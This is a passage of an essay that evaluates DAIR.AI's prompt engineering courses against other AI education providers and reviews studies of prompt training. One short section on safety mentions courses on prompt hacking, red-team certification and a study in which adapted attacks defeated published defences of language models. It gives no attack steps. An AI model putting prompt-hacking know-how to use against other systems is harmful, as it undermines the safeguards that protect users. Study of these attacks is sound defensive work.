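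DAIR.AI nevertheless concludes in *Context Engineering Deep Dive* that the changes turned an unreliable prototype into a "robust, production-ready system". This claim goes well beyond what the example shows. The paid course does have lessons on evaluation, including how to build a set of test questions and choose measures. A short before-and-after test on the free pages would have made the example much more convincing.

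### Does prompt engineering have a future?

Preet and colleagues found that standard prompting techniques do little for models that already reason step by step. Saravia has responded by widening the subject of prompt engineering. In July 2025 he held a session for Academy members on context engineering and how prompt engineering fits into it. In August 2026 he taught a session based on the article "What Comes After the Prompt", which was about "a bigger unit of prompting", in which a user gives an agent a long voice note, the current screen, annotations and exact text all at once, so that it needs fewer corrections later.

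The deep research agent offers some support for this approach. DAIR.AI puts today's date in the instructions because models have no built-in access to it, and agents otherwise tend to search for outdated information. Better reasoning alone doesn't supply the date, the word a company's spreadsheet uses for a finished task, or the user's preference between a fast report and a complete one.

Other parts of the work look less durable. A stronger model may finish all its tasks without a special rule, or keep its labels consistent when given the first row of a spreadsheet. DAIR.AI built its example with Gemini 2.5, and much stronger models now exist, so some of its fixes may no longer be necessary. A coding agent can also find many of the relevant files by itself, so the user has less to supply.

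The disagreement is partly about what "prompt engineering" means. If it means everything people tell a model, it will last as long as people give models work, but that doesn't settle whether they need a course in it. Saravia also has a financial interest in the answer. Describing a task fully, supplying the missing facts and checking the result are probably the safest skills to learn. Special phrases and fixed formats are more likely to lose their value.

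### One instructor and a few products

Saravia is the Academy's founder and lead instructor, and DAIR.AI says that he leads all its research, education and engineering. This lets the Academy respond quickly to new releases. For example, he scheduled a session on GPT-5 for 20 August 2025, within two weeks of the model's release, and told members that he was already testing it. Students also get advice from someone who uses the tools himself. But the teaching depends heavily on one person's time, interests and judgement, so an illness or a new job could disrupt most of it.

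Guests reduce this dependence somewhat. The *DAIR.AI Academy Calendar* listed ten guest sessions between April and July 2025. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher and author, spoke about reasoning models, and Philippe Laban of Microsoft and Hiroaki Hayashi of Salesforce discussed their paper on how models get lost in long conversations. An Academy member taught n8n. Some speakers, such as the founders of mem0, which makes memory software for agents, presented their own products, so they knew the tools well but had little reason to recommend a competitor's.

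The main courses depend on particular products too. The agents course includes lessons on setting up and upgrading n8n, which will date faster than a lesson on retrieval. For at least two runs in 2025, n8n gave students free access, in one case only to the first 200. This lowered the cost of learning and brought n8n potential customers. Students should know about that benefit to n8n, although it doesn't mean that DAIR.AI chose the software for that reason.

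There is a good case for teaching this way, because people who have never built an agent learn a lot from watching one fail. They need working software for that, and n8n lets them build it without first learning to program. DAIR.AI says the agents course has "little theory", which suits people who need a working system soon, although they may find it harder to adapt when a product changes.

Learning to write instructions, tool descriptions and test questions is useful with almost any agent, while learning where to find a setting in n8n is not. Students on the agents course also used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In a free session in June 2026, Saravia showed how he had rebuilt a new Claude Code feature for running complex tasks in other coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and one of DAIR.AI's own.

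## DAIR.AI beside other AI education for practitioners

People who want to learn about prompts and agents have plenty of alternatives to DAIR.AI, many of them free. The closest is Learn Prompting, which DAIR.AI credited as one of the inspirations for the Guide. Sander Schulhoff wrote the first version of Learn Prompting for a college English assignment and published it in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Learn Prompting's free guide now has 13 chapters and comes in 14 languages. Like DAIR.AI, Learn Prompting later added paid courses.

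DeepLearning.AI, led by the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, has a much larger catalogue. It launched its Pro membership in October 2025 with more than 150 programmes (Ng, 2025). Anyone can still watch the course videos for free, but members pay for practice questions, certificates and labs where they build working systems.

Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas started fast.ai in 2016 to teach deep learning to people outside the usual elite. In *About fast.ai* they welcome people who use unfashionable programming languages, have small datasets or lack a Stanford degree. Their main course is free, as is the agents course from Hugging Face, which hosts DAIR.AI's emotion dataset.

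| Organisation | Main teachers | Free | Paid | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR.AI | Elvis Saravia, with guests | The Guide, a text course on agents, some live events | Pro at $49 a month or $350 a year (late 2025); Claude Code course at $799 (July 2026) | Projects, quizzes, live sessions |
| Learn Prompting | Sander Schulhoff and other specialists, several in security | The guide and some courses | Plus at $39 a month, $249 a year or $349 for life | Quizzes, assignments, some projects |
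| DeepLearning.AI | Andrew Ng and staff from AI companies | All course videos | Pro, monthly or yearly; team plan at $25 a user a month | Coding labs with automatic marking |
| fast.ai | Jeremy Howard | Deep learning course and book | Solve It With Code at $500 (late 2025) | Training and publishing models |
| Hugging Face (agents course) | Ben Burtenshaw, Sergio Paniego and colleagues | Everything, including two certificates | Nothing | Quizzes, coding, a scored final project |

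DAIR.AI is not the cheapest of these providers. Lifetime access to Learn Prompting costs a dollar less than one year of DAIR.AI's Pro membership did in late 2025. DeepLearning.AI's team plan, which the company describes in *Plans & Pricing* as similar to Pro, costs $300 per user per year but requires at least ten users. DAIR.AI's higher prices mostly pay for time with Saravia. Learn Prompting, by contrast, has switched its course on attacking AI systems from live teaching to recorded lectures, although most of the reviews on its home page come from students who took the course live.

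The terms for reusing the material also differ, and the Guide's MIT licence is the clearest. Learn Prompting calls its guide open source, and Hugging Face accepts changes to its course through GitHub, but neither names a licence on its main page, so a teacher who wants to republish their material should check the repository first. People can read fast.ai's book and watch DeepLearning.AI's videos for free, but that alone doesn't give them permission to copy either.

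### Short pages and long courses

The Guide suits someone who has a particular question, such as how few-shot prompting works, and wants an answer in a few minutes. It has no set route from beginner to expert, and nobody checks the reader's work. *Welcome to DAIR Academy* promises more structure in the paid courses, with videos, projects and quizzes, but the recorded n8n course takes only a few hours to watch.

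Hugging Face's agents course is more demanding. *Welcome to the AI Agents Course* recommends spending three to four hours a week on one chapter, so the five main chapters take about 15 to 20 hours. Students need basic Python. They learn how agents work, then build them with three programming libraries, including Hugging Face's own. For the final project, each student builds an agent and tests it on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with the results shown on a public leaderboard.

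The final project in Hugging Face's agents course gives students a score for an agent they built themselves. The first certificate requires only the opening unit, but the second requires a practical assignment and the final project. DAIR.AI's agents course is easier to start because it uses n8n, so students don't have to program. Someone who already knows Python can get a longer course and a tested project from Hugging Face for free.

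### New research, mathematics and model training

DAIR.AI covers new research quickly in its weekly paper lists and live sessions, but is slower to add it to the Guide's technique pages. DeepLearning.AI adds material weekly, often with instructors from the companies whose tools it covers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Schulhoff led *The Prompt Report*, a survey of more than 1,500 papers on prompting, and Learn Prompting is adding the survey's findings to its free guide.

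fast.ai is the slowest. Its main course dates from 2022, and Howard (2024), in *A New Chapter for fast.ai*, wrote that it had not released a new one in over two years. This matters less than it would for DAIR.AI, because much of what fast.ai teaches changes slowly. In Howard's *Practical Deep Learning* (2022), students build and publish a model by the end of the second lesson, and later write the training process themselves. They need only school mathematics to begin, and Howard teaches the calculus and linear algebra as they come up.

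The central method is stochastic gradient descent, which improves a model through many small corrections. Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and predicts an output by multiplying its input by w. If w is 3 and the input is 2, the model predicts 6. If the right answer is 10, the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so increasing w will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 3.8, and the prediction improves to 7.6. A language model learns in much the same way, but with billions of parameters and a more complicated error.

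DAIR.AI's early notebooks covered this kind of material and are still free, but the Academy's courses teach people to use finished models. DeepLearning.AI teaches both. It offers Ng's older machine learning courses and newer ones on PyTorch and further training of language models. Hugging Face has an optional unit on retraining a model to call tools. Someone who wants to know why a model fails, or to change the model itself, will learn more from any of these three than from the Academy.

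Most practitioners may not need to go that far. Howard himself argued in 2024 that language models had made AI accessible to people who don't understand training, much as the iPhone had made the internet accessible to people who don't know its protocols. But he thought many people who could build an app with AI in 15 minutes got stuck when they had to fix or extend it.

His answer was a course in which students and an AI system write code together, a line or two at a time, so the students understand the result. *Solve It With Code* cost $500 in late 2025, and its sales page tells people not to enrol if they only want to build things by writing prompts. The course's platform, Solveit, now charges by use and includes free courses.

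DAIR.AI's Claude Code course takes nearly the opposite approach and has students hand whole parts of a job to agents. Coding agents have improved greatly since Howard wrote, so beginners can now get much further before getting stuck. But someone who can't read the code has to rely on the agent, or on tests the agent may have written, to find out whether it works. That may be acceptable for a small internal tool, but it is a poor basis for software that handles customers' money or medical records.

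### Safety and evaluation

Learn Prompting teaches the most about attacks on language models. Its free guide covers prompt hacking, and its instructors include Johann Rehberger, who founded a red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. It also offers a professional certificate in this work, valid for two years. Candidates have 24 hours to answer 40 questions and complete two live challenges.

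The company also takes part in research on the subject. In a paper from October 2025, 14 researchers tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. DAIR.AI's short chapter on risks predates this result, and a developer who relied on the defences in it could easily overestimate their protection.

DAIR.AI teaches evaluation, or testing whether a system does its job, mainly in its paid agents course. Hugging Face has a free optional unit on monitoring and evaluating agents, as well as a scored final project. DeepLearning.AI offers training in evaluation to companies' technical teams. fast.ai focuses more on social issues, covering data ethics in its book and in a free course.

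### Outside use of the Guide

Some public institutions recommend the Guide, including Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), which lists it among more than 20 resources on prompting. BfR describes it as a large, structured library for looking up terms, suitable for beginners and advanced readers. It puts the reading time at about 45 minutes, which is probably enough for the introduction and a few techniques but not for the whole Guide. The list also includes Learn Prompting and a DeepLearning.AI course.

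Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore relies on DAIR.AI more heavily. Three of the four resources in NTU's *Prompt Engineering (advanced)* are DAIR.AI's: the Guide's pages on techniques, its pages on different models and an overview of prompt engineering. These listings are better evidence of standing than GitHub stars because someone at each institution chose the Guide for a particular audience, though they don't show how many people followed the links.

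The Guide's influence on research is harder to judge. DAIR.AI keeps a citation file in the repository so that authors can credit the Guide in a standard way, but the file doesn't show how many have done so. The emotion dataset's influence is clearer.

### Why the learner counts can't be compared

DAIR.AI and Learn Prompting both claim 3 million learners, but the two figures are hard to compare. DAIR.AI's dates from January 2024 and is undefined, while Learn Prompting's is current. Learn Prompting also describes its 3 million in one place as people who have used the platform and in another as people Schulhoff's guide has taught. Someone who opened one page could count as having used the platform but hardly as having been taught.

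*DeepLearning.AI Membership* gives two learner counts, "7M+ Learners" near the top and "over 10 million learners" further down. One may be out of date, or they may count different groups.

fast.ai counts video views, of which it had more than 6 million. A student who watches all nine lessons of the main course adds at least nine views, so 6 million views could come from about 670,000 such students, or from many more people who watched one lesson and stopped. Howard also wrote that hundreds of thousands of people had studied the courses, which is a more useful figure but still doesn't say how many finished.

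The same person can also appear in every total. Counts of completed projects or passed exams would be easier to interpret, although earning a certificate for one introductory unit takes far less work than passing a 24-hour exam.

### What prompt training achieves

No published study appears to have measured what people learn from the Guide or the Academy. The nearest evidence comes from small studies of similar training.

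In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 30 beginners to one of two kinds of training. Half watched 20 minutes of a YouTube tutorial, which BfR also recommends, and then practised with ChatGPT. The tutorial covered clear instructions, personas, output formats and few-shot prompting, so it overlapped considerably with the Guide.

The other half practised writing requirements, the specific conditions that a result must meet. In one exercise they described a version of Tetris, and a chatbot pointed out what they had missed or got wrong, such as swapping the board's rows and columns. If they wrote only that keys should move the pieces, the resulting game might also let pieces move upwards.

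Before and after training, everyone wrote prompts to recreate existing programs, such as a noughts-and-crosses game and a travel adviser. The researchers graded the requirements in each prompt and the program that GPT-4o produced from it. The group that practised requirements improved from 21.9% to 40.9%. The tutorial group started at 24.8% and gained 0.7 percentage points.

The test favoured the first of these groups, because half of the score measured the skill it had practised. But the group's programs also improved by 12.7 points, so the benefit went beyond the wording of the prompts. When the researchers ran the prompts on o3-mini, a model with built-in reasoning, the quality of the requirements predicted the quality of the result even more closely than with GPT-4o, so people evidently still had to specify what they wanted when using stronger models.

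The Guide is more like the tutorial, since it gives readers explanations and examples but no feedback on their own prompts. The Academy's projects and live sessions can provide some feedback. Ma and colleagues' result is a good reason for DAIR.AI to add exercises of this kind to the free pages, though people who look up a technique for a task at work may learn differently from volunteers who watch a video before a test.

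*Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026) tested a 45-minute lesson on 55 engineering students. One group learned to write prompts that describe a program's input, output and the steps between them, and include an example. The other spent the same time learning to read code. The prompting group's test scores rose by 10.8 percentage points and the other group's by 1.1. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and only the prompting group had practised on problems in the test's format, which may explain part of its lead.

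Students' confidence rose much more than their skill. The prompting group rated their ability to work with language models 35.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. The code-reading group's ratings rose by 21.9 points, although they had received no lesson in prompting and hardly improved on the test. Students can sincerely feel much more capable after a course that taught them very little, which is a good reason to be wary of testimonials, including those that DAIR.AI and Learn Prompting use in their advertising.

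Learning a technique also doesn't guarantee better results. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) tried two versions of a medical prompting method on 36 clinical cases. The method helped three models choose relevant diagnostic tests, but its effects on other clinical tasks were mixed and sometimes harmful.

Mehra, Singi and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coach*, tested a tutor that works inside a programmer's code editor and asks questions about weak prompts, such as what a function should do with an empty list. After an hour with it, 15 professional developers raised their average prompt score from 63.0 to 71.7 out of 100. They improved most at stating constraints and planning for errors. They did not improve at clarity, where they had already scored best. The researchers scored prompts on the same qualities the tutor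 coaches and did not report whether the resulting code was better.

Mehra and colleagues argue that videos, books and online courses are a poor way to teach prompting because they go out of date quickly and can't respond to a learner's own work. Both criticisms apply to parts of the Guide. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the developers would have learned less from an hour with the Guide. The researchers also work for Accenture, which built the tutor.
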